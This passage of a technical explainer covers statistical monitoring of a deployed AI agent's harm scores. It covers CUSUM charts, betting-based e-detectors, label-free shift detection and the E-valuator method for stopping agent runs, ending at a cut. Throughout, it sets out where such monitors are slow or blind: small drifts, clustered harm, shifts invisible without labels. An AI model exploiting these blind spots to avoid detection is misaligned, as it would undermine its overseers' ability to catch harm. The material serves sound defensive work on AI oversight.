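On day eight, *S* reaches 6.63 and passes the alarm limit of 5.9, which keeps false alarms at least a year apart on average if the scores are right. The total never returned to zero, so it measures the evidence from all eight days. Those days' counts are about 760 (*e*^6.63) times as probable if the odds have doubled as they are if nothing has changed. This does not make the odds of drift 760 to 1, because drift may have been improbable to begin with, and a CUSUM always measures from the starting day that gives the strongest evidence of drift.

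After a doubling, *S* climbs by 0.61 a day on average and takes about ten days to reach 5.9. The earlier rule of six harmful actions in a day takes about as long but gives false alarms more than twice as often.

The chart is much worse at detecting smaller changes. *S* rises on average only if the audit sample contains more than 2.3 harmful actions a day, 44% more than predicted. If harm rises by 25%, *S* still tends to fall back to zero, and the chart may take a very long time to raise an alarm. A chart tuned to a smaller increase would do better but would be slower to catch a doubling. Textbooks on factory measurements make the same compromise. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* advises subtracting from each measurement the normal average plus half the shift one wants to detect. The 2.3 here is close to the equivalent midpoint between 1.6 and 3.2.

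A cut-off can also become too strict, so the company needs another chart to detect falling risk. For halved odds, the daily evidence is *W* = 0.801 − 0.693*k*. With the same alarm limit, this chart would take more than three weeks on average to detect a halving, because harmful actions are rare and their absence is therefore weak evidence. Even with no harmful actions, it would take eight days to raise an alarm.

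### Getting more evidence from 400 labels

The company can detect drift faster without labelling more actions by using the uneven audit described earlier, which takes 100 of the 400 labels from the 500 actions nearest the cut-off. The sample should then contain about 2.4 harmful actions a day instead of 1.6. After a doubling, *S* climbs by 0.92 a day and reaches 5.9 in six to seven days instead of about ten. Because the chart compares each action with its own score, it needs no audit weights as long as the chance of an audit depends only on the score.

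Oversampling helps even more with a separate chart for the actions nearest the cut-off. That chart would detect the change in the earlier example, where harm doubled among the 500 and fell among the rest, while the overall chart would show nothing unusual. With 100 labels a day from this group, detecting the doubling would take about 11 days. With an evenly drawn daily sample of 400, which contains only about 21 such actions, it would take nearly eight weeks. The company can run similar charts for other groups, such as permission changes, although each extra chart adds false alarms.

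For a stretch, a harmful action's score affects its weight as well as the total predicted. Under the combined drift in the earlier table, a harmful action scored 0.02 adds 0.79 to the chart because actions with that score would be harmful more often than predicted, while one scored 0.001 subtracts 0.69 because actions with that score would be harmful less often. The chart measures one pattern of miscalibration, not the amount of harm, so a harmful action such as leaking a password can lower the alarm statistic.

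### The same eight days on two other charts

A Shewhart chart, named after the statistician Walter Shewhart, judges each day on its own. The software guide *Constructing Charts for Proportion Nonconforming (p Charts)* gives the usual default, an alarm limit three standard errors from the expected value. For the audit sample, the upper limit is

1.6 + 3 × √(400 × 0.004 × 0.996) ≈ 5.39,

so the chart raises an alarm on day six, when labellers find six harmful actions. This is two days before the CUSUM, but the chart is just the simple six-a-day rule under another name, with the same frequent false alarms. If the company requires seven harmful actions instead, false alarms come only about every two years. The chart then misses all eight days in the table and takes about 23 days on average to detect a doubling.

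A Shewhart chart is better at detecting a sudden jump in harm. Eight harmful actions in one day would set off even the stricter Shewhart chart, but would raise a CUSUM starting at zero to only 3.95. A company could reasonably run both charts.

An exponentially weighted moving average chart falls between a Shewhart chart and a CUSUM. It combines each day's count with the previous average, for example by adding 0.2 times the new count to 0.8 times the previous average. Montana State University's *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Charts* explains that a weight of 1 on the new count gives a Shewhart chart, while a weight near 0 makes the chart behave much like a CUSUM.

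Starting from an average of 1.6, the eight counts give the values in the last column of the table. Once the chart has run for some time, its three-sigma limit is

1.6 + 3 × 1.26 × √(0.2/1.8) ≈ 2.86.

The average falls a few thousandths short of this limit on day four and passes it on day six. In a chart's first few days, however, the average varies less because it still depends heavily on its fixed starting value. The exact limit for day four is 2.75, so a newly started chart would raise an alarm that day. Montana State University recommends using exact limits early on because they greatly improve detection then.

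One chart signaled on day four and the other on day eight, but this doesn't show that the first is better, because the charts allow different rates of false alarm. Lowering any chart's limit enough will make it signal quickly. A fair comparison requires setting both charts to the same average time to a false alarm, then measuring how long each takes to detect the same drift.

### What Lorden and Moustakides proved

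Gary Lorden made that comparison precise in 1971 with a criterion described in *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of his work. Among all methods whose average time to a false alarm is at least some chosen length, the best is the one with the shortest average detection delay in the worst case. The worst case is the combination of the drift's starting time and the record before it that makes the average delay longest. For a CUSUM, the worst record is one that leaves *S* at zero just as the drift begins.

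Lorden proved that the CUSUM is asymptotically optimal, meaning that the ratio between its worst-case delay and the best possible one approaches 1 as the required time to a false alarm grows. According to *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration* (2022), George Moustakides proved in 1986 that the CUSUM is exactly optimal by Lorden's criterion for any required time to a false alarm.

These are strong results, but a monitored agent is unlikely to meet all their conditions. The formal statement in *Optimality of Non-Restarting CUSUM charts* (2012) assumes that every observation follows one distribution before the change and another from then on. *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) notes that the standard problem also assumes both distributions are known. In the example, the scores would have to be exactly right at launch, the odds would have to exactly double, the mix of scores would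 have to stay the same, and the outcomes would have to be independent. If a faulty script deletes ten files in an hour, the ten harmful actions share a cause, so they are hardly independent evidence.

The company will not know the size of the drift in advance. *Minimax Robust Quickest Change Detection* (2009) allows for this with a range of possible distributions before and after the change. Under certain conditions, the best worst-case method is a CUSUM built for the least favourable pair in that range, roughly the two distributions that are hardest to tell apart. This chart generally detects drift more slowly than one designed for the drift that actually occurs, but the paper gives a limit on how much slower it can be in the long run. This supports tuning the chart to the smallest drift the company would act on.

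Some changes are temporary. If a bad update goes out on Monday and engineers withdraw it on Thursday, an alarm the following week comes too late to help. *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration* cautions that the usual criteria may be unsuitable for such changes, and focuses on the probability of detecting a change within a set time.

A small error in the starting calibration can make alarms much more frequent even if nothing changes after launch. If harm was already 10% more common at launch than the scores predicted, the guaranteed average time to an alarm with no further change falls from a year to less than three months. To measure the launch rate with a standard error of 10%, the company would need about 100 harmful actions in its audit sample, or two months of labels. *Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models* (2026) reports a related problem with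 a CUSUM for AI models in mobile networks. When the researchers set its baseline from a short calibration period, false alarms came sooner than their theory predicted, partly because occasional extreme values made the usual measure of variation unreliable. Continually re-estimating the baseline from recent data does not solve the problem, because the baseline can absorb slow drift.

### Alarm limits that move with the mix of scores

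A fixed alarm limit can give too many false alarms when the agent's work changes, even if every score stays correct. The same problem arises in monitoring surgeons, because some operate on sicker patients than others. Wittenberg studied it with the records of 6,994 heart operations at a British hospital, using a CUSUM that compared deaths with each patient's predicted risk. For the same surgical skill and alarm limit, there was an average of one false alarm per 7,500 operations with the original mix of patients, one per 4,342 with a much higher-risk mix, and one per 12,434 with a much lower-risk mix.

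Each operation on a higher-risk patient provides more evidence, so both false and true alarms tend to come sooner. When Wittenberg reset the limit for each mix to restore the average of 7,500, the chart detected a doubling of the odds of death after 142 operations in the high-risk group and 296 in the low-risk group. An agent that moves from editing text to managing payments would have a similar effect on its company's chart.

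Hospital regulators can set a separate limit for each hospital. *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care* proposes using simulation to choose limits that suit the number of cases and their mix of risks. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (Franck, Driscoll and colleagues, 2025) calculates a new limit at every step. Its calibration CUSUM extends an earlier chart for surgeons, which detected only shifts and processed one patient at a time. The new chart can also detect stretches and process several predictions at once. It needs only the scores and the outcomes, so it works for a monitor whose internal workings the company can't inspect.

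To set the limit for a given day, the company would:

1. simulate 5,000 sets of outcomes for the audited actions, making each action harmful with a probability equal to its score
2. calculate *W* for each set and add it to a value of *S* drawn at random from the previous day's simulations that stayed within the limit
3. replace any negative total with zero
4. set the limit at the value that only a chosen share of the simulated totals exceeds.

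If the scores are right and there has been no earlier false alarm, the chance of one is then about the same each day. If that chance is 1/365, the limit on the first day of the running example is only 2.56, because *S* has had no time to build up. The limit rises as *S* builds up. If the agent's work becomes riskier, the simulations use the new scores and the limit adjusts.

The chance is not exactly 1/365, because harmful actions come in whole numbers. Crossing a limit of 2.56 on the first day takes seven harmful actions. Seven or more would occur by chance about once in 770 days, and six or more about once in 170 days.

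### How fast the calibration CUSUM detected drift

Franck and colleagues tested their chart on simulated scores spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each step supplied one prediction, three predictions, or a random number of predictions. They set the chance of a false alarm at 0.005 per step, which should give a false alarm every 200 steps on average.

With calibrated scores, the average time to a false alarm ranged from 205 to 234 steps. The researchers attribute the difference from 200 to the same problem with whole numbers. Individual times varied widely, as expected when the chance of an alarm is constant. In the setting with the longest average, a tenth of the runs gave a false alarm within 41 steps, and another tenth lasted more than 500.

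They then changed *δ* or *γ* to 2 or to 1/2. The average time to an alarm fell to between 14 and 43 steps. Alarms came sooner with more data per step, averaging 28 to 43 steps with one prediction per step and 16 to 20 with three.

The company's own chart is unlikely to be this quick with so few labels. When scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a doubling of the odds adds about 0.039 to *S* per prediction on average. An audited action scored 0.004 adds only about 0.0015, because it will almost certainly be harmless even if the odds have doubled. A day's 400 labels therefore provide about as much evidence as 16 of the simulated predictions.

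The simulations also favored the charts, because each chart was set to detect exactly the drift introduced in the simulation. The researchers did not test how a chart performs when the actual drift differs from the one it was set to detect.

### When unfamiliar images arrive

The main case study in the same paper is closer to what happens when an agent gets a new kind of task. It uses CIFAR-10, a public set of 60,000 small colour images of ten kinds of object. Franck and colleagues trained a neural network to distinguish vehicles from animals, as one might to detect illicit traffic in a nature reserve.

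The network's raw scores were far too confident. In an analysis of 10,000 test images, the best correction had a *δ* of 0.89 and a *γ* of 0.17, which pulled most scores sharply towards the middle. The researchers therefore corrected the scores before monitoring them for drift to a *γ* of 1/2, which would make the corrected scores too extreme again.

In the first scenario, the network trained on all ten kinds of image. The researchers used 2,500 further images to correct its scores, then monitored the scores on the remaining 7,500. The chart for the corrected scores raised no alarm. For the raw scores, *S* rose quickly and kept rising.

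For the second scenario, they left birds and planes out of the training and the correction. The first 3,500 monitored images contained neither, and the chart raised no alarm. From image 3,501 on, about half the images showed birds or planes, and the chart raised an alarm at image 3,533.

That is fast, but detection depended on the chart. The researchers ran four versions on the same images. The charts for a *γ* of 1/2 and a *δ* of 2 detected the change, but those for a *δ* of 1/2 and a *γ* of 2 missed it, even after thousands of unfamiliar images. Those two charts tested for errors in the opposite direction, so the new outcomes counted as evidence against the drift they were designed to detect. Franck and colleagues recommend running several charts at once if nobody knows in advance how calibration will fail.

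A chart of the inputs might detect new kinds of image before outcome labels are available. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) describes a CUSUM that tracked how far the data in two collections of COVID-19 audio recordings had moved from their usual distribution. But a change in the inputs doesn't always make the scores wrong, and scores can also go wrong on inputs that look familiar. An input chart is therefore useful as an early warning, but any change to a cut-off has to be based on outcomes.

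New kinds of work may also arrive more gradually than the birds and planes did. Franck and colleagues expect slower detection if unfamiliar images appear only now and then. For the operations agent, a new task that makes up 1% of its actions would contribute about four labels a day to an evenly drawn audit sample. Even if the monitor badly underestimated the task's risk, the overall chart could take months to signal. A separate chart for the task would help only if the company also audited more of those actions.

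## Tests that stay valid however often the log is checked

Unlike a CUSUM, an ordinary significance test is not designed for daily checking. Suppose the team tests at the 5% level whether harm is more common than the scores predict. If the scores are right, running the test once carries a 5% chance of a false alarm. Repeating it after every batch of labels and acting on the first significant result makes a false alarm much more likely.

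### How repeated testing raises the error rate

With a separate test at the 5% level on each day's labels, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%. The chance grows more slowly if each test uses all the labels collected so far, because successive tests share most of their data, but it still grows. For roughly normal data, it is about 19% after ten equally spaced tests and 37% after a hundred. Farran (2026) warns in *When Your Model Stops Working* that a test repeated this way will eventually give a false alarm even if the model never changes.

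Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, measured false alarms in a common way of monitoring AI judges. After every new observation, a team reruns a test at the 5% significance level on a rolling window of recent differences between the judge's scores and human scores. This procedure gave a false alarm in 75% of the data streams where nothing had changed. In streams where the judge did change, 16 of 60 alarms came before the change.

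One fix is to divide the 5% chance of a false alarm among the tests. The first test might get 3%, with later shares shrinking in proportion to 1/*i*², so that the thirtieth gets about 0.003%. This is valid but stricter than necessary, because it ignores how much the tests overlap. In simulations reported in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021), such corrections gave looser bounds than a method based on betting at every sample size.

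### A bettor who cannot expect to profit

Imagine a bettor who starts with one unit of money and bets on each outcome label. For an action scored *p*, the bettor's wealth is multiplied by 2/(1 + *p*) if the action was harmful and by 1/(1 + *p*) if it was harmless. If the true probability of harm is *q*, the average multiplier is

2*q*/(1 + *p*) + (1 − *q*)/(1 + *p*) = (1 + *q*)/(1 + *p*).

This equals 1 if the score is right and is below 1 if the score is too high. The bettor can therefore expect to profit only if some actions are riskier than their scores. The bettor's wealth is an e-process, a running measure of evidence against a hypothesis, in this case that no action is riskier than its score.

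A short argument limits how often the bettor can get rich by luck. Suppose the bettor stops as soon as wealth reaches 20, or on day *n* if it has not reached 20 by then. If the hypothesis is true, no bet was favourable, so the average final wealth is at most the starting 1. Because wealth is never negative, that average is also at least 20 times the probability of having reached 20:

1 ≥ average final wealth ≥ 20 × P(wealth reaches 20 by day *n*).

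The probability is therefore at most 1/20, or 5%, however large *n* is. This is Ville's inequality, published by Jean Ville in 1939. More generally, the probability that wealth ever reaches 1/*α* is at most *α*, so the team can check the log after every label and stop whenever it likes.

These multipliers come from the same likelihood ratios as the CUSUM for doubled odds, so the logarithm of the wealth is the CUSUM's running total without its floor at zero. In the eight-day example, a bettor who starts on day one has 1.6 units after the first day, 1.3 after the second, 4.3 after the third and 27.6 after the fourth. Wealth passes 20 on day four, so the company can then reject the hypothesis that the scores are right or too high, with at most a 5% chance of ever rejecting it wrongly.

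Given everything earlier in the log, each action's probability of harm must be no higher than its score. The outcomes don't have to be independent or follow one fixed distribution, and the mix of scores can change from day to day. Clustered harm, such as ten deletions by one faulty script, breaks the requirement on probability. If all ten fall in one day's audit sample, the test counts each as separate evidence, and the bettor's wealth rises about 207-fold.

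A more cautious bettor could bet only on the day's total. With 1.6 harmful actions predicted and *k* found, this bettor multiplies wealth by

1 + 0.5 × (*k* − 1.6) = 0.2 + 0.5*k*.

If the predicted total is right on average, this bet is fair no matter how the harm clusters within a day. Ten deletions now multiply wealth by only 5.2. But because the bet is more cautious, wealth in the eight-day example passes 20 on day six instead of day four.

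Betting can also produce a range of plausible harm rates. Suppose the company runs one bettor against each possible rate and, at each check, keeps every rate whose bettor has never reached 20. The resulting ranges form a confidence sequence. With at least 95% probability, all of them contain the true rate, if that rate stays constant. An ordinary confidence interval, such as the 30-day one calculated earlier, has its 95% guarantee only if the team chooses the day of analysis in advance.

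### Starting a new bettor every day

A bettor who starts at launch may have almost nothing left by the time drift begins. After 100 days without drift, the bettor typically has less than 10⁻²¹ of a unit and would need about 80 days of doubled odds to recover. A running total without the CUSUM's floor has the same problem.

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, solve this by starting a new test at every moment. In the example, a new bettor arrives each day with one unit, and the company adds up the wealth of all the bettors so far:

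new total = (previous total + 1) × today's multiplier.

This total is an e-detector, and it needs no more storage than a CUSUM. The company raises an alarm when the total reaches 365.

| Day | Harmful among 400 | Wealth of the day-one bettor | Total for all bettors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 4 | 4.3 | 10.1 |
| 4 | 5 | 27.6 | 72.1 |
| 5 | 1 | 11.2 | 29.6 |
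| 6 | 6 | 145 | 397 |
| 7 | 3 | 235 | 644 |
| 8 | 4 | 760 | 2,091 |

The alarm comes on day six. False alarms are guaranteed to be at least 365 days apart on average. Each day adds one new unit of money, and no bet is favourable, so the average total at the moment of an alarm can't exceed the average number of days until that alarm. The total at an alarm is always at least 365, so the average number of days must be at least 365 too.

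This is a weaker guarantee than Ville's inequality gives for a single bettor. An e-detector will probably give a false alarm eventually, whereas a bettor who starts at launch has at most a 5% chance of ever giving one. Shin and colleagues note that restarted tests can keep the stronger guarantee if the bettors' starting stakes add up to no more than one unit, but later bettors then have to start with very little. If the stakes were 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, the bettor for day 1,000 would start with about a millionth of a unit and, after a doubling of the odds, would need about 23 extra days to make up for it.

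The company doesn't know how large the drift will be, so it also has to choose what to bet on. Shin and colleagues prove that an average of e-detectors is also an e-detector. The company could therefore average four e-detectors designed for increases of different sizes and keep the alarm limit at 365. If the odds double, the average is at least a quarter of the total for the detector designed for a doubling, so the alarm comes at most two or three days later than with that detector alone. Taking the largest of the four instead would break the guarantee. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) uses restarted tests to monitor risk models' calibration slope, which measures the stretching of scores described earlier.

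Shin and colleagues also show that an e-detector can work without a model of the data. They monitored the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team's points margin in each game to find when the team improved. They assumed only that no margin exceeded 80 points and that the average before any improvement was −1 or lower. They set the detector to average at least 1,000 games between false alarms, and it signalled during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had returned to the team.

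But an e-detector can still fail if the data never fit its hypothesis. For example, scores that were slightly too low at launch would be enough to cause false alarms, as with a CUSUM. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) applied e-detectors to the data streams of a deployed forecasting system, and they raised alarms in all 135 runs at every alarm limit tested. The paper recommends testing the deployed software on data known to be free of drift and reporting how often it raises an alarm.

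### Raising alarms only for harmful changes

An agent's work can change without making its scores less accurate. Podkopaev and Ramdas therefore test for an increase in a chosen measure of error instead of any change in the data. They use a labelled sample from before deployment to calculate an upper bound on the original error rate. After deployment, they use a confidence sequence to calculate a lower bound on the current rate, and update this bound as labels arrive. The test raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than a set tolerance. The probability that it ever raises a false alarm is at most the sum of the two bounds' error probabilities.

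In one experiment, they trained a neural network on clean images of handwritten digits and then fed it distorted ones in batches of 50. The test allowed the error rate to rise by up to ten percentage points, and they repeated it 50 times for each kind of distortion. Only shifting the digits sideways or up and down was consistently harmful, although it looked like the mildest change to a person. In another experiment, they added three levels of fog to the CIFAR-10 images described earlier. The model gave a set of possible labels for each image, and the test allowed the share of sets containing the right label to fall by up to five percentage points. Only the thickest fog consistently reduced that share by more than five points.

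The tolerance has to suit how often the event occurs. In the researchers' simulations, a labelled sample of 1,000 left the original error rate uncertain by about 2.5 percentage points. That is acceptable for a tolerance of five points but useless for an agent whose harm rate is 0.4%. For that agent, the company would need a much larger sample and a relative tolerance, such as a 25% increase. The method allows relative tolerances. If the error rate varies over time, the test tracks its average since deployment, so, like the monitor built by Zhang and colleagues, it responds slowly to new drift.

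The method in *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) is instead designed to adapt to mild changes. For each new case, it calculates the share of labelled cases from before deployment that were at least as strange, where "strange" might mean having a large prediction error. If nothing has changed, this share is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A bettor can profit if the shares begin to cluster, for example near 0 because most new cases are unusually strange.

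The ordinary version of this bet raises an alarm at almost any change, including a move towards easier cases. WATCH avoids many of these alarms by giving more weight to the earlier cases that resemble current ones. A second bettor uses only the inputs, and its winnings determine when the reweighting starts. Comparing the two bettors helps to identify the cause of a problem:

- If only the input bettor profits, the inputs have changed but the method has adapted.
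- If both profit, the new inputs are probably too different for the method to adapt.
- If only the main bettor profits, the relationship between inputs and outcomes has probably changed.

Prinster and colleagues tested the first case with data on American medical spending, changing the mix of people after the 500th of 3,000 data points. The ordinary version raised an alarm even though the model's prediction intervals still contained the true value at least 90% of the time, while WATCH raised none. The researchers also brightened some of the CIFAR-10 images. Only the ordinary version raised an alarm when the brightening was slight and more than half the images were untouched. Both versions raised one when the brightening was strong and 30% of the images were untouched.

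The researchers compared how quickly WATCH and an older test by Podkopaev and Ramdas detected changes in the relationship between inputs and outcomes, giving each a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm. On three datasets, WATCH took an average of 116, 190 and 173 observations, while the older test took 537, 603 and 803. Much of this advantage disappeared when both methods used restarts and had the same guaranteed average time to a false alarm. WATCH then took 102, 156 and 143 observations, compared with 111, 154 and 193. The ordinary version, without reweighting, was about as fast as WATCH throughout, so the benefit of reweighting is fewer needless alarms.

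The theory also needed a correction because the first four versions of the paper omitted the condition that new cases can depend on which cases came before but not on their order. The omission doesn't affect the experiments, but an agent whose memory makes each action depend on the previous one could violate this condition.

### Monitoring before labels arrive

All these tests need outcome labels, which may come weeks after an action. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) replaces the labels with estimates from a second model trained to predict the first model's errors. These estimates are often too poor to average, so the method uses older labelled cases to choose a level above which an estimate usually indicates a large error. After deployment, it tracks the share of cases with estimates above that level, using a confidence sequence to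 allow for repeated checking.

This is easier than predicting each error accurately. Across artificial shifts in four datasets, the method detected 83% of the harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. When the researchers instead put the estimated errors directly into Podkopaev and Ramdas's test, that test detected 67% of the harmful shifts, and 41% of its alarms were false.

Real differences between places and years were harder to detect. The researchers used US census data from 2014 to train a separate model for each state and Puerto Rico to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. They tested each model on the other places over five years. The method detected 48% of the harmful shifts, compared with 1% for the simpler test, and about 2% of its alarms were false. The new data began at observation 3,300, and the method raised the alarm at observation 3,727 on average.

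The false-alarm guarantee requires that cases the second model wrongly flags be no more common, on average, after deployment than before, which nobody can check without labels. Missed drift is a greater danger for a safety threshold than false alarms. If an update doubles the harm from actions scored 0.01 without changing how those actions look to the second model, its estimates will stay the same, and no amount of unlabelled data will reveal the problem.

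*Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that also works without outcome labels, but learns what to bet on. After each observation, the method looks for a feature that has become more common and bets that it will appear in the next observation. The payoff depends on how that next observation compares with a calibration set collected before the change. The guaranteed time between false alarms is exact only as the calibration set becomes very large, but 30 examples were enough in the paper's tests.

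In one version, a language model proposes the features as yes-or-no questions. The researchers tested it on restaurant reviews by raising the share that mentioned ambiance from 52% to 88%. The language model found the right question, and this version detected the difference faster than all but one of the methods that fixed their target in advance, including one designed to look for ambiance. The exception was an idealised method built from the true difference.

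They also monitored AI-drafted clinical notes and doctors' edits to them in a rheumatology department over the 60 days before and after a model update. This time the fastest methods used numerical representations of the text. But the hospital's AI team found the questions more useful, because they showed that doctors were restructuring less and deleting less unnecessary text. The update had improved the notes, so the alarm had correctly detected a harmless change. A company could use such a monitor to decide which actions to label first.

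### Stopping a single agent run

Repeated checking causes the same problem within one task. If a monitor scores an agent's progress after every step and stops the run at the first bad score, a long run has many chances to be stopped by mistake. Calibrated scores don't prevent this, because calibration at each step doesn't control the chance of an error over the whole run.

In *E-valuator*, Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026) treat each run as a sequential test of the hypothesis that it will succeed. After every step, they calculate how many times more probable the scores so far would be in a failing run than in a successful one. If they knew this ratio exactly, it would be an e-process, and stopping each run when its ratio reached 20 would end at most 5% of successful runs. But they have to estimate the ratio from a few hundred labelled runs, and errors in the estimate can break this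 5% guarantee, which comes from Ville's inequality.

They therefore set the limit from a separate group of labelled runs. For each successful run in the group, they record the highest value the estimated ratio reached, then choose a limit that few of those values exceed. A team needs at least 59 successful runs for this step to be 95% confident of stopping at most 5% of successful runs, and with fewer than 59 the method never stops a run.

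The researchers tested E-valuator with three agents on six sets of maths problems and general questions. On one set of questions, they allowed it to stop up to 40% of successful runs. It stopped 31% of successful runs and 78% of failing ones. A threshold of 1/*α* with the same estimated ratios stopped 84% of failing runs but also 41% of successful ones, just over the limit. On one set of maths problems, E-valuator kept 86% of the agent's original accuracy while using 84% of the tokens.

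Losing up to four successful runs in ten may be reasonable for saving computing costs, but a safety team would care more about the failing runs that the method doesn't stop. Sadhuka and colleagues note that swapping the two hypotheses lets the same method limit missed failures. They suggest using it to detect harmful runs early, but their experiments measured only whether the final answers were correct.

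### When to choose a CUSUM instead

The CUSUM from the previous section is also an e-detector. It tracks the wealth of the richest bettor instead of the total wealth of all bettors, and its alarm limit of 5.9 is the natural logarithm of 365. With the same limit, the total never signals later than the CUSUM, and in the example it signals two days earlier, partly because it allows more false alarms.

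If the scores are exactly right and the outcomes are independent, this CUSUM's false alarms are probably several years apart, much longer than the guaranteed 365 days. A company confident in both assumptions could use simulation to find a lower limit that gives about one false alarm a year and detects a doubling perhaps two or three days sooner. Shin and colleagues note that good knowledge of the data before a change can justify a much lower limit for a CUSUM, but they recommend the total without it.

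Tests with weaker assumptions usually take longer to detect a change. A cautious bettor who starts on the day the odds double takes about 14 days on average to reach 365, compared with about ten for the original bettor. In those four days, the agent would carry out about 150 more harmful actions than the scores predict. The delay is worth accepting if harm often comes in clusters, because a single faulty script could otherwise set off the alarm.

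In practice, a CUSUM does not always detect a change faster than an e-process. Li compared an e-process with a Page-Hinkley detector, a type of CUSUM, on a judge's scores for a fixed set of human-labelled cases. The Page-Hinkley detector was tuned on separate drift-free data to limit its false alarms. When an update made the judge slightly more lenient, the e-process detected the change in all 60 runs, while the tuned detector did so in only 8%.

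Betting also lets a team change its methods during monitoring. If early labels suggest that the problem lies in permission changes, the team can audit more of them and bet more heavily on them from the next day without losing the guarantee. If the team were using a CUSUM with a simulated limit, it would have to recalculate the limit after such a change.

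## Setting the false alarm rate

The alarm limit of 5.9 in the running example comes from a single requirement, that false alarms be at least a year apart on average. A company that starts from this requirement may get a chart that rarely gives false alarms but detects drift too slowly to be useful. It is better to choose the smallest drift worth catching, then the longest tolerable delay in catching it, then the number of investigations that staff can handle, and to calculate the alarm limit last.

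### The smallest drift worth catching

If harm doubles, the agent carries out 38 more harmful actions a day, which adds 3,800 to the expected daily loss. A 25% rise adds only nine or ten actions and 950 to the daily loss, but it can go unnoticed for much longer. If it lasts 40 days, it adds the same expected loss as a doubling that lasts ten.

Detecting small drifts takes far more labels than detecting large ones. The table's figures are for a company that builds a separate CUSUM for each size of increase and gives each an alarm limit of 5.9.

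| Increase in the odds of harm | Average delay with 400 labels a day | Labels a day for a ten-day delay |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 16 weeks | 5,300 |
| 50% | 32 days | 1,400 |
| 100% | 10 days | 400 |

Catching a 25% rise within ten days would mean labelling more than half of the actions that run. It takes less labelling to run two charts on the same 400 labels, one built for a doubling and one for a 25% rise. According to *Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models*, running *J* charts means raising each limit by ln *J* to keep the same guaranteed time to the first false alarm. For two charts that is 0.7, so both limits become 6.6, and the chart for a doubling takes about one day longer to detect one.

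These delays are also calculated for a sudden drift. If the odds of harm instead rise steadily and take 60 days to double, the evidence *W* is negative on average until harm has risen by 44%, which takes about 26 days. *S* then needs roughly another 25 days to reach 5.9. By the time of the alarm, the agent has carried out about 860 more harmful actions than predicted, compared with about 380 after a sudden doubling. The wireless study uses the same kind of approximation for gradual changes, and its measured delays were 0.70 to 0.94 times the predicted ones.

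### From delay and staff time to an alarm limit

The tolerable delay runs from the start of the drift, so it includes the wait for labels. If the company can accept about 500 extra harmful actions after their rate doubles, it has 13 days to detect the change. If labelling takes three days, that leaves ten days for the chart to signal.

Staff time is the other constraint. The number of investigations open at once is the number of alarms per week multiplied by the weeks each investigation takes. With one false alarm a week and three weeks per investigation, three investigations would always be open even without real drift. A quick first check can save some of this time. In *Recursive Governance*, Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026) propose a monitor of agents' written reasoning that has two limits. If an agent exceeds the first, a person reads a sample of its recent reasoning. The agent goes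 offline if it exceeds that limit by more than half or stays above it for too long.

Suppose the company can afford one false alarm a year. For a CUSUM built from log-likelihood ratios and updated once a day, an alarm limit *h* guarantees an average of at least *eʰ* days to a false alarm, if the scores are right and the days are independent. The limit is therefore

*h* = ln 365 ≈ 5.9.

*Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* (2022) sets its limit in the same way, by making this lower bound equal to the required average.

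The guarantee is for the average number of updates between false alarms, not the number of days. If the company updated the chart after each of its 400 daily labels, a limit of 5.9 would guarantee an average of only 365 labels between false alarms, which is less than one day's worth. The actual average would still be years, but guaranteeing one year would require a limit of ln 146,000, or 11.9. A team that copies an alarm limit from another chart should check how often that chart updates.

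With 400 labels a day, the limit of 5.9 gives an average delay of about ten days, so this design just meets all three requirements. If it had not, the company would have had to pay for more labels, accept more false alarms or stop trying to catch the smallest drifts, because changing *h* only trades delay against false alarms.

### An average of a year is not a quiet year

A manager who hears that false alarms come once a year on average may expect most years to pass without one. In fact, most years would contain at least one. If the average time to a false alarm is *A*, the probability of one within *m* days is approximately

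1 − *e*^(−*m*/*A*).

With *A* = 365, the probability of at least one false alarm is 8% within 30 days and 63% within a year. Half of first false alarms come before day 253.

The formula assumes that the chance of an alarm is small and stays the same each day until one occurs. In *Asymptotic Exponentiality of the Distribution of First Exit Times*, Pollak and Tartakovsky (2007) prove that this assumption becomes accurate as the alarm limit rises, for a class of charts whose statistic moves according to fixed probabilities and settles into a stable pattern. An agent that does risky maintenance only at the end of each month would violate the fixed-probability requirement.

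Simulations of charts used to monitor surgery agree closely with the formula. Gombay, Hussein and Steiner (2011), in *Monitoring binary outcomes using risk-adjusted charts*, ran a CUSUM designed to detect a doubling in the odds of death 5,000 times with no change in risk, and the average time to a false alarm was 6,967 operations. Given that average, the formula predicts a false alarm before operation 3,000 in 35% of runs (about 35% in the simulations), before operation 6,000 in 58% (57–60%) and before operation 9,000 in 73% (70–71%).

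If the company wants at most a 5% chance of a false alarm in a year, it needs a higher limit. We can calculate one without the approximation by using the bettors from the previous section. Their total after a year is at most 365 on average, even if betting stops at an alarm, so the chance that the total reaches 7,300 within the year is at most 365/7,300, or 5%. A CUSUM with a limit of ln 7,300 ≈ 8.9 has the same guarantee. The higher limit increases the average delay after a doubling from ten days to about 15.

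Gombay and colleagues instead designed four tests with about a 5% chance of a false alarm over 9,600 operations, after which monitoring has to start again. When the odds of death doubled at operation 3,000, the CUSUM took an average of 183 further operations to signal, if it had not already given a false alarm. The four tests took between 946 and 1,081. When the change came at operation 9,000, none of the four tests signalled in more than 31% of runs before monitoring ended. Raising the CUSUM's limit from 4.5 to about 7.8 would have met the same 5% target with a delay of roughly 350 operations. An advantage of the four tests is that nobody has to choose the size of the change in advance.

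### When the conversion fails

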